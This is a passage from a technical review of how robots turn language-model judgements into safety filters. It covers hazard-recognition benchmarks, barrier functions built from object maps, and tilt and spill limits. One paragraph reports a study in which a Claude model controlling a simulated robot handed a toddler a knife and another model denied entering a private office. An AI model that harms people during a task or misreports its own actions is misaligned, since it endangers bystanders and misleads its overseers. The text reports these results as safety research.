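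The benchmark contains 1,512 such pairs. Each has one image, one safe instruction and one unsafe instruction, so a model that judges by the image alone gives the same answer twice and gets one of the two right. Trained experts scored the severity and likelihood of the harm from each unsafe instruction, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Lu and colleagues kept the instruction if the product of the two scores was at least 9. This rule leaves out rare catastrophes, since an outcome with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood scores only 5. A safety filter may well need to prevent such outcomes, so a good score on this benchmark would not be enough to qualify a model for use in a safety filter.

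The researchers tested 16 models but left three Google models out of the averages because they were related to the software that had generated the images. On average, the other 13 recognised 88.1% of the safe instructions but only 30.1% of the unsafe ones, and got both answers right in 24.1% of pairs. The best model on this measure, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 38.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 15.7%.

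The models' typical error was to call both instructions in a pair safe. They approved both in 64% of pairs, rejected both in 6%, and gave different answers in 30%. When their answers differed, they were right four times out of five. The models were not guessing, since coin tosses would give different answers in half of the pairs and be right in only half of those, or 25% of all pairs.

To find out where the models went wrong, Lu and colleagues had each one write down what it saw, what it knew about the risk and what it predicted, before giving a verdict. Another language model then compared the text of every wrong answer with a reference explanation. In the cases where a model had missed a hazard:

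- 78.2% did not mention the decisive feature of the scene, such as the curtains.
- 19.3% mentioned it but not the relevant rule or mechanism, such as that a flame ignites fabric.
- 1.3% got both right but gave a verdict that contradicted their own reasoning.

The remaining 1.1% passed all three checks. Rule errors were more common for contamination and health hazards, at 22–28% of all errors, perhaps because what makes a surface unhygienic is often invisible.

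These figures suggest that models fail mostly before they start to weigh the risk. They don't prove that the models failed to see the curtains, because a model may register an object and leave it out of its explanation. One of the paper's experiments supports this possibility. The researchers trained two small models on 2,418 examples from the benchmark, using a training signal that directly adjusts the model's preference for "Unsafe" over "Safe" as its final word. On 303 new pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 27.7% to 90.8% of pairs correct, and Ministral-8B from 10.2% to 90.8%. Such brief training probably didn't improve either model's vision much. More likely, the models could already make out the relevant objects and learned to take them into account. They may also have learned how unsafe instructions in this benchmark tend to be worded. Training a model on the instructions without the images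 would show how much that contributes.

The images further complicate the results because a text-to-image model generated them. In a check with 50 real photographs and newly written instructions, the 16 models got 49.4% of pairs right on average, compared with about 27% on the generated images. Their ranking was similar. The tendency to approve too much therefore isn't just a by-product of artificial images, but the exact percentages depend heavily on the test set. The models are also from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

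Lu and colleagues cite two other benchmarks. MSSBench keeps the request fixed and changes the image. ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal and colleagues introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), covers physical dangers and constraints more broadly. For a particular robot, a designer can fairly easily build matched pairs of cases that differ only in whether the cup in the gripper is full or whether a laptop is present in the photograph. A model that gives the same constraints for both cases has failed to account for a difference that should change them.

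### The opposite bias

Models can also give too many false warnings. *EMBGuard* (2026) includes a test of guardrails, which are models that check each step of a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The tasks come from IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks in which the robot has to remove a hazard before taking a risky step. Gemini-2.5-Pro caught 88.2% of the hazards, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct.

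Qwen3-VL-32B caught 70.8% of the hazards in that test but only 33.2% of the failures in the eleven-model test. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that a model's bias depends partly on the question and images it is given. A designer can't assume that a model that is cautious in one application will be cautious in another, so the model has to be tested with the same prompt, cameras and kinds of object as the finished robot.

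### From written scenarios to a simulated robot

The tests described so far examine only models' answers. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared models' answers with their actions. The researchers gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but much less safe when controlling the robot. For example, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

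The comparison helps to locate the error. A written scenario supplies the facts in words, so good answers there show that the models can judge the situation once they know what it is. The researchers attribute the drop to models that often failed to understand their surroundings, which is a failure to see. The knife result alone cannot establish this for each run, since the robot would deliver the knife whether the model had overlooked the toddler, misjudged the danger or lost track of what it was carrying. (Another of the study's results, in which Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, concerns honesty and not recognition.)

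Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures and that the rates do not reflect those in the real world. The results therefore do not show that a household robot running Haiku 5.5 would hand over a knife in three out of ten similar situations. The contrast between the two conditions is more informative than the number, and is directly relevant to testing a source of constraints. A language model that works from a list of objects, as in Brunke and colleagues' system, is in much the same position as one given a written scenario. Accuracy on such lists measures the model's judgement, and high accuracy carries over to the robot only if the software that makes the list has detected the toddler and the knife.

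Tabbara and colleagues added explicit constraints to the instructions of π0.5, the VLA that had produced their simulated runs. When told "do not hit or grasp any object", it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way. When told to open a drawer without touching anything else, it picked up the bowl and put it on top of the drawer. They suspect that its training data contained no such constraints. These two examples don't establish how often the policy violates constraints, but they show that putting a correct constraint in its prompt isn't enough to ensure that it complies.

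## Turning detected objects into a barrier function

Because a policy can ignore a constraint in its prompt, the filter has to enforce it. To do so, the filter needs the value of the barrier function h at the gripper's position and the direction in which h increases. A pair such as (laptop, above) contains neither, so the system has to locate the laptop in the scene and define h from the region above it.

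### From images to an object map

A depth camera records a colour and a distance for every pixel. A segmentation model produces a mask for each object, which is the set of the object's pixels. Lee and colleagues compared three such models on six scenes with 31 objects. SAM 2.1 took about 1.3 seconds per image, found 29 objects and produced no spurious masks. FastSAM took about 8 milliseconds and found all 31 objects, but it produced spurious masks in every scene, which is a less serious error for a safety filter than missing masks.

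The program then turns each masked pixel into a point in space. For a pixel in column u and row v with depth d, the standard camera model gives

X = d(u − c_x)/f_x, Y = d(v − c_y)/f_y, Z = d

Here (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image, and f_x and f_y are the focal lengths in pixels. The robot that Ravichandran and colleagues used has a camera with f_x = 552 and c_x = 320. A pixel in column 596 at a depth of 2 m is therefore 2 × 276/552 = 1 m to the right of the camera's axis. If the camera overestimates the depth by 10%, the estimated position is 20 cm too far along the axis and 10 cm too far to the right.

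Brunke and colleagues next label each object using CLIP, a model that converts images and words into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar when the word fits the image. They compare each object's embedding with those of the categories in a public dataset of indoor scenes and choose the closest. CLIP can handle any word, but this system chooses only from the dataset's categories, so an object that isn't among them gets the name of something similar.

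Brunke and colleagues combine 50 to 200 images of each scene. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) software estimates the camera's position for each image, so the program can place all the points in one coordinate system. The merging method comes from *ConceptGraphs* (2023), which represents a room as a 3D scene graph. The graph contains objects, each with its points and embedding, and the relations between them, such as a cup standing on a table. If the points from a new mask lie close to those of an existing object and the embeddings are similar, the program adds the new points to that object. Otherwise it creates a new object.

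A matching rule that is too strict splits one laptop into two objects with overlapping forbidden regions, which is mostly harmless. If the rule is too loose, the laptop may merge with the book beside it. The merged object has only one label, and if that label is "book", the language model is never asked about a laptop. Errors in the camera's estimated pose cause similar problems. A 2° heading error shifts an object 5 m away by about 17 cm, which may be enough to create a duplicate.

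Other systems skip the full map and search the image only for objects that the model or the user has named. CORE and *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) both do this with SAM 3, a segmentation model that accepts text. This avoids labelling everything in the room, but it works only if the segmentation model recognises the name it receives.

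### Forbidding the space above an object

To represent "above", Brunke and colleagues copy the laptop's points, move the copy up beyond the robot's reach, and fit a closed surface around both sets. The surface is a superquadric, a family of shapes that ranges from ellipsoids to rounded boxes:

g(x) = (|x₁/a₁|^(2/ε₂) + |x₂/a₂|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |x₃/a₃|^(2/ε₁)

h(x) = g(x) − 1

The coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ give the gripper's position relative to the centre and axes of the shape, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are half the shape's length along each axis. The shape is an ellipsoid when the exponents ε₁ and ε₂ are both 1, and it approaches a box as they approach zero. On the surface, g is 1, so h is zero there, negative inside and positive outside.

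This h is smooth but does not measure distance. Suppose the column above a laptop has a half-width of 18 cm and ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.2, which makes it fairly box-shaped. Along the first axis, h is (x₁/0.18)¹⁰ − 1. With α(h) = 2h, a gripper 36 cm from the column's surface may approach at only 0.11 m/s, whereas using that distance as h would allow 0.72 m/s. Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² in one demonstration, which is much less restrictive far from the column.

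The steep formula is a bigger problem inside the column. Halfway between the centre and the edge, h is almost −1 and hardly changes with position. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier condition would require the gripper to leave at 18 m/s. No ordinary arm can move that fast, so the optimisation problem has no solution. If h were plain distance instead, the required speed would be 0.18 m/s. A designer who uses superquadrics therefore needs a separate rule for constraints added when the cup is already above the laptop.

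One superquadric fits an open laptop badly, so Brunke and colleagues fit one to the keyboard and another to the screen. The filter enforces an inequality for each. Each h applies to a single point at the end of the arm. If an 8 cm wide cup is centred on that point, its rim enters the column 4 cm before h reaches zero, so the designer has to enlarge the column by at least 4 cm.

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues instead draw a box around the held object and evaluate their function at its corners, the centres of its faces and its middle, using the lowest value. They also avoid fitting a shape to the hazard. After extending the laptop's points upwards to a fixed height, they count the points in each small cube of space and blur the counts to get a density ρ. They then compute

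Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref/ρ(x))/κ

ρ_ref is a fraction β of the median density at the hazard's points, and κ sets how far the field's influence extends. Γ is below 1 inside the region and above 1 outside, so Γ − 1 has the signs a barrier function needs. The paper itself uses a different type of controller, which bends the robot's path around the region. The method can follow irregular shapes, but the density depends on how many points the camera recorded. Parts of the laptop that are far from the camera or partly hidden may be too sparse to count as dangerous. Lowering β includes them but also enlarges the region everywhere else.

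### Marking regions on the floor

A wheeled robot needs only a flat map. Santos and colleagues take the box that the detector draws around an object in the image, use the depth readings to project it onto the floor, and add the result to the failure set:

new failure set = old failure set ∪ projected box

A box usually includes more than the object. A circle, for example, fills only 79% of the square around it. Santos and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend segmentation for future work. The formula also cannot remove regions, so a region added by a false detection remains until someone resets the map.

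Feng and colleagues draw tighter outlines by combining two segmentation models. One accepts free text but produces blurry edges. The other divides the image into regions with accurate edges, without knowing which region the instruction refers to. The program keeps each accurate region that sufficiently overlaps the blurry one. It combines the depth readings from successive images in a 3D grid, which averages out some of the noise, and flattens the result into a floor map O_i for each constraint. The barrier is then

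h_i(x) = SDF(x; O_i) − buffer_i

The signed distance function (SDF) is the distance to the edge of the marked area, and is negative inside it. If a user asks for 0.25 m of clearance from cars and the nearest car is 0.40 m away, h is 0.15 m. Flattening the map also marks the floor under a table as part of the table, as an instruction such as "do not go beneath tables" requires.

CORE applies its operators to the image, so each predicate becomes a set of pixels. After subtracting the unsafe pixels from the safe ones, the program projects both sets onto a floor grid with 20 cm cells and counts how many safe and unsafe points land in each cell. A cell is safe if

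n_safe/(n_safe + n_unsafe) ≥ 0.5

and h is the signed distance to the edge of the safe area. Its gradient is a vector of length 1 that points away from the nearest unsafe cell.

The margin for AROUND is fixed in pixels, so the physical margin around a wet-floor sign, for example, depends on the camera and the robot's position when it saw the sign. The program widens the mask with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. On the real robot's camera, this is 14 cm at a distance of 3 m and 32 cm at 7 m. The simulated camera has a shorter focal length, which doubles both figures. Widening the region on the floor map instead would avoid this variation.

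### Regions that are too small or too large

The wording of an instruction can affect the region as much as the geometry does. In Santos and colleagues' home-gym test, described earlier, the ratio of inferred to true area was 0.83 for "floor mat and weights" and 4.04 for "exercise station". In a second scene, where the robot had to stay off a rug, the ratio stayed close to 1 whether the instruction called it a "carpet", an "expensive rug", a "rug" or a "rug in the hallway". This is probably because a rug is one object with a visible edge, while an exercise station has no clear boundary.

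A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the region is in the right place. If the inferred region has the right size and shape but is shifted sideways by half its width, the ratio is exactly 1 and half the rug is unprotected. Santos and colleagues therefore also measured the overlap between the inferred and true regions as a share of their combined area. It was fairly low in both scenes, partly because the program discards pixels beyond a set distance from the robot. They found that this had little effect on the robot's behaviour, which depends mostly on nearby detections. For safety, the most useful measure would be the share of the true region that the inferred region covers. With a ratio of 0.83, that share cannot exceed 83%.

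Small errors in the width of the forbidden region matter most in tight spaces. Suppose a robot 50 cm wide drives down a corridor 120 cm wide, with a 60 cm rug along one wall. It has 60 cm of free floor and can pass. If the forbidden region is 15 cm too wide, only 45 cm remains and the robot stops. If it is 15 cm too narrow, the robot can drive 15 cm onto the rug without violating the barrier condition.

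Feng and colleagues measured the effect of oversized regions by combining Santos and colleagues' box-based detection method with their own filter. In 20 simulated runs with areas to avoid, such as rugs and a swimming pool, an oversized region kept the robot from reaching its goal in time in nine runs with the box method and one with Feng and colleagues' own method. The box method also violated the constraint in six of the 20 runs, while theirs never did. Large regions therefore do not guarantee safety, because a detector can draw too large a box in one image and miss the object in the next.

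### Putting risk into the distance field

The constructions above treat a region as forbidden or allowed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs*, make the response depend on what the obstacle is, in two places. Their system builds a 3D map from an ordinary colour camera and labels each surface. Before computing distances, it discards surfaces that don't count as obstacles and expands the others by a margin that depends on their class. In simulation, the margins were 15, 5 and 0 cm for high, medium and low risk. The barrier h(x) is the distance d(x) to the nearest expanded surface, and the filter enforces

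ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α_l h(x)

where the gain α_l depends on the class l of that surface.

Suppose a dog and a cardboard box are each 50 cm from the robot. The dog has a margin of 15 cm and a gain of 1, and the box has no margin and a gain of 2. Then h is 0.35 m for the dog and 0.50 m for the box, so the robot may approach the dog at 0.35 m/s and the box at 1 m/s. The margin keeps the robot at least 15 cm from the dog however long it tries to approach, while the lower gain only slows it down. AlphaAdj, the system in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, changes only the gain, α. It still gave a person 0.405 m more clearance than a harmless object, presumably because a robot on its way to a goal passes an obstacle before it has time to get close to the boundary.

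Zhang and colleagues had an operator steer a small robot towards a dog and a basketball, 12 times each. With the filter running, the robot's closest approach averaged 41 cm from the dog but only 14 cm from the ball. Their larger test, with 486 simulated journeys, is less convincing. Around high-risk objects, the semantic margins reduced the collision rate from 14.6% to 11.6% and raised the average clearance by only 6 mm, while the share of the distance to the goal that the robot covered fell from 67% to 53%. They also assigned risk levels by object size, so this test shows the effect of different margins but not whether the system can tell dangerous objects from harmless ones.

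The method keeps one distance field for all classes, which makes each lookup fast, but the filter then responds only to the nearest expanded surface. If the box is 30 cm away and the dog's expanded boundary is 32 cm away, the filter uses only the box's gain and direction until the dog's boundary becomes the nearest. By then, the robot may be approaching the dog faster than the dog's gain allows.

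*CoSMO* (2026) also assigns a required clearance to each label and checks it for every nearby map cell. If the clearances are 1 m for a person and 20 cm for a box, mislabelling a person as a box would let the robot pass 80 cm too close, so *CoSMO* does not rely directly on the VLM's raw labels.

A semantic risk field goes further and assigns a degree of danger to every point in space. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) learns such degrees from videos of people, with a VLM supplying the initial estimate. Its output is an image in which every pixel has a risk value, and Lee and colleagues object that this identifies dangerous surfaces but not how far the danger extends into the space around them. Their own field, which uses the six directional weights described earlier, covers the whole workspace. For each object, the risk at a point is

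V = φ(A·w) × exp(−d²/(2σ²)), with φ(u) = 50u + (10⁶ − 50)u²⁰⁰

Here w is the model's risk weight for that direction, σ is its fading distance, d is the length of the shortest path through free space to the object, and A is the straight-line distance divided by d. The power of 200 makes the risk very large when A·w is close to 1 and negligible otherwise.

In one test, a table above the laptop lengthened the path from 23 to 39.5 cm and reduced the risk from about 308,000 to 0.9, which is reasonable for a table that covers the whole laptop. But the same formula reduces the risk almost 10,000-fold for an obstacle that lengthens the path by only 5%, such as a pen holder between the cup and the laptop, which water could easily splash past. A designer could turn the risk field V into a barrier function h(x) = c − V(x), where c is the highest acceptable risk. With this φ, however, small objects could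 open gaps in the forbidden region, so a filter would need a formula less sensitive to path length.

### Barriers with kinks

| Construction | h(x) | Unit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superquadric | g(x) − 1 | None | Smooth, but almost zero deep inside the region |
| Blurred point density | ln(ρ_ref/ρ(x))/κ | None | Smooth at a single point |
| Projected boxes | Signed distance to the boxes | Metres | Has kinks |
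| Combined masks | Signed distance minus buffer | Metres | Has kinks |
| Cell counts | Signed distance to the edge of the safe cells | Metres | Has kinks |
| Class-dependent margins | Signed distance after expansion | Metres | Has kinks |

*OGM-CBF* (2024) notes that the gradient of signed distance has length 1 wherever it exists. A change of 1 cm in h therefore corresponds to 1 cm of movement towards or away from the boundary, which makes α easy to choose. But the gradient does not exist at points equally close to two boundaries. In the middle of a passage between a rug and a glass cabinet, moving a millimetre can change which boundary is nearest and reverse the gradient. The filter's commands may then jump back and forth. The forward invariance theorem stated earlier also assumes a smooth h.

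One remedy is to replace the minimum of several barriers with a smooth approximation, as *SemSafe-3DGS* (2026) does for maps made of many small blobs. A common formula for two barriers is

h(x) = −(1/k) ln(e^(−k·h₁(x)) + e^(−k·h₂(x)))

With k = 20 per metre and both boundaries 10 cm away, h is 6.5 cm, which is below the true minimum of 10 cm and therefore cautious. In a narrower passage, with both boundaries 3 cm away, h is −0.5 cm although the robot is still outside both regions. The two gradients also cancel, so no command can raise h and the filter has no solution. *Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns that this kind of smoothing can make the gradient vanish. A larger k reduces the error but makes the bend in h sharper.

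Other researchers keep the kinks and extend the theory. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) uses a generalised gradient. At a kink, this is the set of all gradients found immediately around it and their weighted averages. A command that meets the barrier condition for every member of the set is safe on both sides of the kink. In the passage, this requirement limits the robot's speed towards both the rug and the cabinet at the same time.

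A third option is to compute a smooth h for the entire map. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) does this by solving Poisson's equation with h fixed at zero on every obstacle surface. The same equation describes the shape of a stretched membrane under pressure. Between two walls, signed distance has a sharp ridge, while the Poisson solution for constant pressure is a smooth parabola. Its gradient is zero in the middle, but h is positive there, so the robot can stand still. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) adjusts such a function according to what each obstacle is, which gives different objects different margins.

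Zhang and colleagues estimate the gradient numerically at the robot's position instead of using any of these remedies. They argue that this works well enough in practice, but the theorem for smooth barriers doesn't cover their method.

### Hidden objects and old maps

Even a smooth barrier function depends on an accurate map. A camera records only the surfaces in its line of sight, so a laptop hidden behind a cereal box gets no constraint. Brunke and colleagues reduce this risk by photographing the scene from many positions. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues use a single image from the start of the task, which makes their system faster to set up but more likely to miss hidden objects.

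CORE updates its map while driving, but uses only depth readings between 3 m and 7 m. It ignores closer readings because nearby obstacles block the view and make the VLM's answers less reliable, and farther ones because the depth estimates are poor. The robot therefore relies on earlier observations for the 3 m of floor directly ahead, which takes almost nine seconds to cross at 0.35 m/s. A new spill there would not appear on the map. In simulation, noise also produced false depth readings, which created obstacles that did not exist and blocked the robot.

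The robot still needs to remember what it saw earlier, since a hazard doesn't disappear when the robot turns away. *OGM-CBF* keeps such obstacles in its map for this reason. But memory also preserves mistakes. Suppose five images have each added 40 safe points to a cell in CORE's map before the VLM recognises a wet-floor sign. If every later image adds 40 unsafe points, the cell is marked unsafe only after the sixth of these later images. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would mark it unsafe after the first, but a single false alarm in a new cell would then take nine safe images to correct.

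Zhang and colleagues' labels are similarly slow to change. Each surface has a weight, which increases by a new label's confidence if that label matches the surface's current one and decreases by it if the two conflict. The current label changes only when the weight becomes negative. After ten images labelled "chair", it takes eleven labelled "dog", all with equal confidence, to change the surface's label.

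Moving objects make old information dangerous more quickly. Brunke and colleagues assume that nothing moves except what the robot is carrying, and Feng and colleagues also assume a static environment. If a boundary moves, h changes even when the robot stands still, and the condition needs an extra term:

∂h/∂t + ∇h·ẋ ≥ −α(h)

*Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) extends this condition to signed distances with kinks. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s and the boundary around them is 50 cm away. With α(h) = 2h, the robot may not move any closer. A filter that treats the person as stationary would let the robot approach at 1 m/s, so the gap would close at 2 m/s.

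Even with the correct condition, a map update can change h suddenly. If the VLM recognises a hazard only when the robot is already beside it, h may drop from 0.5 m to −0.2 m between two control steps, and no earlier command could have prevented this. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore have to assume that an update never marks the robot's current position as unsafe, so the system must recognise and locate every hazard before the robot reaches it.

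## Writing limits on tilt, speed and handling

A forbidden region limits where a robot may move a cup, but the robot can still spill water in permitted space by tipping the cup or braking hard. Instructions such as "keep it upright", "go slowly near this" and "handle with care" concern how the robot moves and grips. A filter can treat them as hard constraints, which are inequalities that every command must satisfy, or as soft constraints, which are penalties that it weighs against following the nominal command.

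### Keeping an object upright

When the language model returns "constrained rotation", Brunke and colleagues take the gripper's orientation at pick-up as the reference. They first write the limit as an inequality:

Δψ_min ≤ log(R_des R_curᵀ)^∨ − ψ ≤ Δψ_max

The matrices R_des and R_cur describe the reference and current orientations. The logarithm turns the difference between them into a vector whose direction is the axis of the rotation back to the reference and whose length is the angle of that rotation. The vector ψ is the rotation that the command would produce in the next control step, so the middle term is the error after that step. If the cup is 4° off and the command would tip it another 2°, the error would be 6°, and a tolerance of 5° would rule out the command.

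This inequality is linear in the command, so it would fit into the filter's quadratic program, but it can leave the program without a solution. If a bump has tipped the gripper by 8°, a tolerance of 5° demands a correction of 3° within one step. At 45 steps a second, the gripper would have to turn at 135° per second, which the joint limits or another constraint may rule out. To reduce this risk, Brunke and colleagues replace the inequality with two costs:

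minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + w₁‖log(R_des R_curᵀ)^∨ − ψ‖² + w₂‖ψ‖²

The first penalty pulls the gripper back towards the reference, and the second discourages fast turning. For "free rotation", both penalties have zero weight. The spatial, collision and joint limits remain hard constraints in the program.

The rotation limit therefore lacks the guarantee that the hard constraints have. Suppose a gripper turns about one axis, and w₁ times the length of a control step equals 2 per second. If the operator keeps commanding a turn of 0.5 rad/s, the tilt grows until the pull towards the reference balances the command, at 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 rad, or 14°. Doubling the command doubles the tilt to 29°. A larger w₁ reduces both angles, but the final tilt still depends on the commanded turn rate. A hard constraint, such as avoiding a shelf, can also force the cup to tip, whatever the weight.

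A designer who wants a hard limit on tilt could use the barrier function h = θ_max − θ, where θ is the angle from upright. The barrier condition then allows a gradual recovery. With α(h) = 2h, a gripper 3° beyond the limit has to return at 6° per second instead of 135° per second. This makes the program less likely to be unsolvable, though it can still be unsolvable when several constraints conflict.

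In a scene with books, Brunke and colleagues found that the gripper's median angular speed was 75.39% lower when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. The cost terms clearly have an effect, but angular speed measures how fast the gripper turned, not how far, and a slow turn can still spill the water. The zero violations reported for the full filter don't show whether the cup tilted too far either, because a cost has no boundary to violate. The costs also treat all axes alike, so they penalize turning the cup about its own vertical axis even though that spills nothing.

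### Slowing down near an object

Brunke and colleagues implement "caution" by flattening α, the function that limits how fast h may decrease. In one demonstration with the cup and the books, they compared α(h) = h² with α(h) = h²/4. At h = 0.4, the first lets h fall by at most 0.16 per second and the second by at most 0.04. A gripper that always approaches as fast as the condition allows takes 2.5 seconds to reduce h from 0.4 to 0.2 in the first case and 10 seconds in the second. The researchers set the level of caution by hand, so the comparison tests the mechanism and not the language model's choice.

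The factor of four is relative, since h has no unit for these shapes. Outside the box-shaped column from the previous section, which has a half-width of 18 cm, h reaches 0.4 only 6 mm from the surface, where the cautious setting permits an approach at 0.5 mm/s. For an ellipsoid of the same half-width, h reaches 0.4 at 3.3 cm from the surface, where the permitted speed is 3 mm/s. The same word from the model can therefore produce quite different behaviour, depending on the shape the software has fitted.

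Flattening α restricts only how fast h can decrease, so it does not set a general speed limit. It does not slow a gripper that moves parallel to the boundary, which leaves h unchanged, or one that moves away, which increases h. Far from the boundary, h is large, so even the cautious setting permits a fast approach. A robot could carry a knife past a person at full speed as long as the distance between them did not shrink.

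Feng and colleagues write speed limits explicitly. With a small correction, their formula for a limit that applies near an object is

l(x) = max(SDF(x; O) − buffer, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω))

where v and ω are the robot's speed and turning speed, and SDF is the signed distance to the object's area O. The minimum is positive only if both speeds are below their caps. The maximum is positive if the robot is either outside the buffer or slow enough. Suppose the instruction is "move slowly near the sofa", with a cap of 0.3 m/s and a buffer of 1 m. A robot 0.8 m from the sofa at 0.5 m/s gets −0.2 from both terms and violates the constraint, whichever way it is heading. (The published formula subtracts the buffer from the whole maximum. Here, that would also lower the speed cap by 1 and forbid the area altogether.)

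Since a robot can't slow down instantly, the filter has to look ahead. At its maximum braking of 3 m/s², the simulated robot needs 0.36 m to slow from its top speed of 1.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s, so it has to start braking that far outside the buffer. In 30 simulated runs with instructions of this kind, the robot complied in 93%, compared with 17% when the filter used only geometry. Feng and colleagues note that their filter, which samples possible futures over a short horizon, doesn't formally guarantee that the robot stays safe indefinitely.

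On an arm, a cap on the gripper's total speed is not linear in the command. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, keep their speed limits linear by limiting each of the three axes to the total cap divided by √3. A cap of 0.3 m/s becomes 0.17 m/s per axis. The combined speed cannot exceed the cap, but motion along a single axis is limited to a speed 42% below it.

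### When a cup spills

Keeping a cup upright and moving it slowly are both indirect ways of keeping the water below the rim. If we ignore sloshing for now, the tilt limit follows from the cup's dimensions and how full it is. A cup 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide, filled to 8 cm, has 2 cm between the water and the rim. When the cup tips by an angle θ, the water's surface stays level and climbs the lower side by R tan θ, where R is the radius of 4 cm. The water reaches the rim when tan θ = 2/4, at 26.6°. If the cup is filled to 9.5 cm, only 0.5 cm remains and the water spills at 7.1°.

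Acceleration tilts the water too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated planning and control for obstacle-aware spill-free liquid transport*, use the relation (a_z + g) tan θ = a_x, where a_x and a_z are the cup's horizontal and vertical acceleration, g is 9.81 m/s² and θ is the angle of the water surface. Adding the tilt of the cup gives the condition for not spilling:

θ_cup + arctan(a_x / (g + a_z)) ≤ arctan((H − f) / R)

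H is the height of the cup and f is the fill level. The tilt θ_cup is positive if it lowers the side where the acceleration piles up the water. If the first cup leans 10° toward that side, 16.6° remain, so a_x must stay below 9.81 × tan 16.6° ≈ 2.9 m/s². The limit would be 4.9 m/s² if the cup were upright and 7.3 m/s² if it leaned 10° the other way.

Suppose a filter enforces the limit of 2.9 m/s² but one of the quantities behind it is wrong:

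| Actual situation | Spill angle | True limit at the actual tilt |
|---|---|---|
| All quantities correct | 26.6° | 2.9 m/s² |
| Filled to 8.5 cm, not 8 cm | 20.6° | 1.8 m/s² |
| Filled to 9 cm, not 8 cm | 14.0° | 0.7 m/s² |
| 10 cm wide, not 8 cm | 21.8° | 2.0 m/s² |
| Leaning 12°, not 10° | 26.6° | 2.5 m/s² |
| Accelerating downwards at 3 m/s² | 26.6° | 2.0 m/s² |

The fill level matters most, because an error of half a centimetre reduces the permitted acceleration by more than a third. It is also the hardest quantity to measure. The arm's joint sensors can supply the tilt and acceleration, and a depth camera can measure the cup, but weighing the cup would reveal the fill level only if the robot also knew the weight of the empty cup. The label "constrained rotation" does not specify any of these quantities.

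Sloshing lowers the limits further. Engineers often model the liquid as a pendulum hanging in the cup. If the acceleration starts abruptly, a pendulum without friction first swings to twice its steady angle. The steady angle can then be only half of the 16.6° available to the leaning cup, which lowers the acceleration limit from 2.9 to about 1.4 m/s².

The filter's braking can cause a spill. With α(h) = 2h and h measured as distance, a gripper approaching at 0.5 m/s initially decelerates at 2 × 0.5 = 1 m/s². With α(h) = 10h, it starts braking later and initially decelerates at 5 m/s², which is more than even the upright cup tolerates. A flatter α therefore helps prevent spills as well as protect the laptop.

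Hynninen and Kyrki studied emergency stops with a real arm and a water container 8 cm wide, as wide as the example cup. They limited the angle between the water surface and its rest position in the container to 5°, which suits a container filled to within 3.5 mm of the rim. Their controller predicts the sloshing with a pendulum model. Across six test conditions, the largest angle ranged from 5.0° to 6.2°. With a controller that penalised jerky motion equally but ignored the liquid, it ranged from 8.3° to 26.4°. The worst of these stops would have brought the water almost to the rim of the first example cup. In the conditions with the most sloshing, their controller took about 1.0 second to stop the arm, compared with 0.7 for the one that ignored the liquid.

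The researchers also gave the controller wrong values for the pendulum length, which depends on the container's shape and fill level. A length 50% too long led to harder braking and an angle of 7.7°, while one 50% too short led to a slower stop and an angle of 3.9°. When the shape is uncertain, the designer can therefore underestimate the length, accepting a slower stop to reduce the risk of a spill.

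Their spill limit is soft, but it works differently from Brunke and colleagues' rotation penalties. The controller may exceed the limit by an amount δ, called slack, with a large penalty per unit. There is no penalty inside the limit, so the cup can move freely there. If the penalty is large enough, the optimiser uses slack only when no available motion satisfies the limit. A designer can also record δ to see when the controller planned to exceed the limit and by how much.

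A robot can carry liquid more steadily by tilting the cup as it accelerates than by holding it upright. Wang and colleagues use a robot arm to lean the cup into the motion, as waiters do with a tray, so that its axis stays perpendicular to the predicted water surface. At 2.9 m/s², the cup leans 16.6° forwards. They compared this with a constant orientation on the same ten paths and measured the liquid with a camera. Tilting reduced the largest movement of the surface by 23% on paths between shelf levels and by 34% on paths into a shelf. Brunke and colleagues' costs would resist this tilt, because they pull the cup back to its pick-up orientation.

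In 30 further runs with three drinks and two cups filled to 90%, the arm spilled nothing. Wang and colleagues' rule leaves out the fill level and most of the effect of the cup's shape, so it gives the best tilt but not how far the cup can deviate from it without spilling. The spill angle gives that margin. The researchers suggest adding a CBF filter that covers both obstacles and the liquid. This filter would have to include acceleration in its state or limit how much the commanded velocity changes from one step to the next. At 45 steps a second, an acceleration limit of 2.9 m/s² allows a change of about 6.5 cm/s per step.

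### Knives and fragile objects

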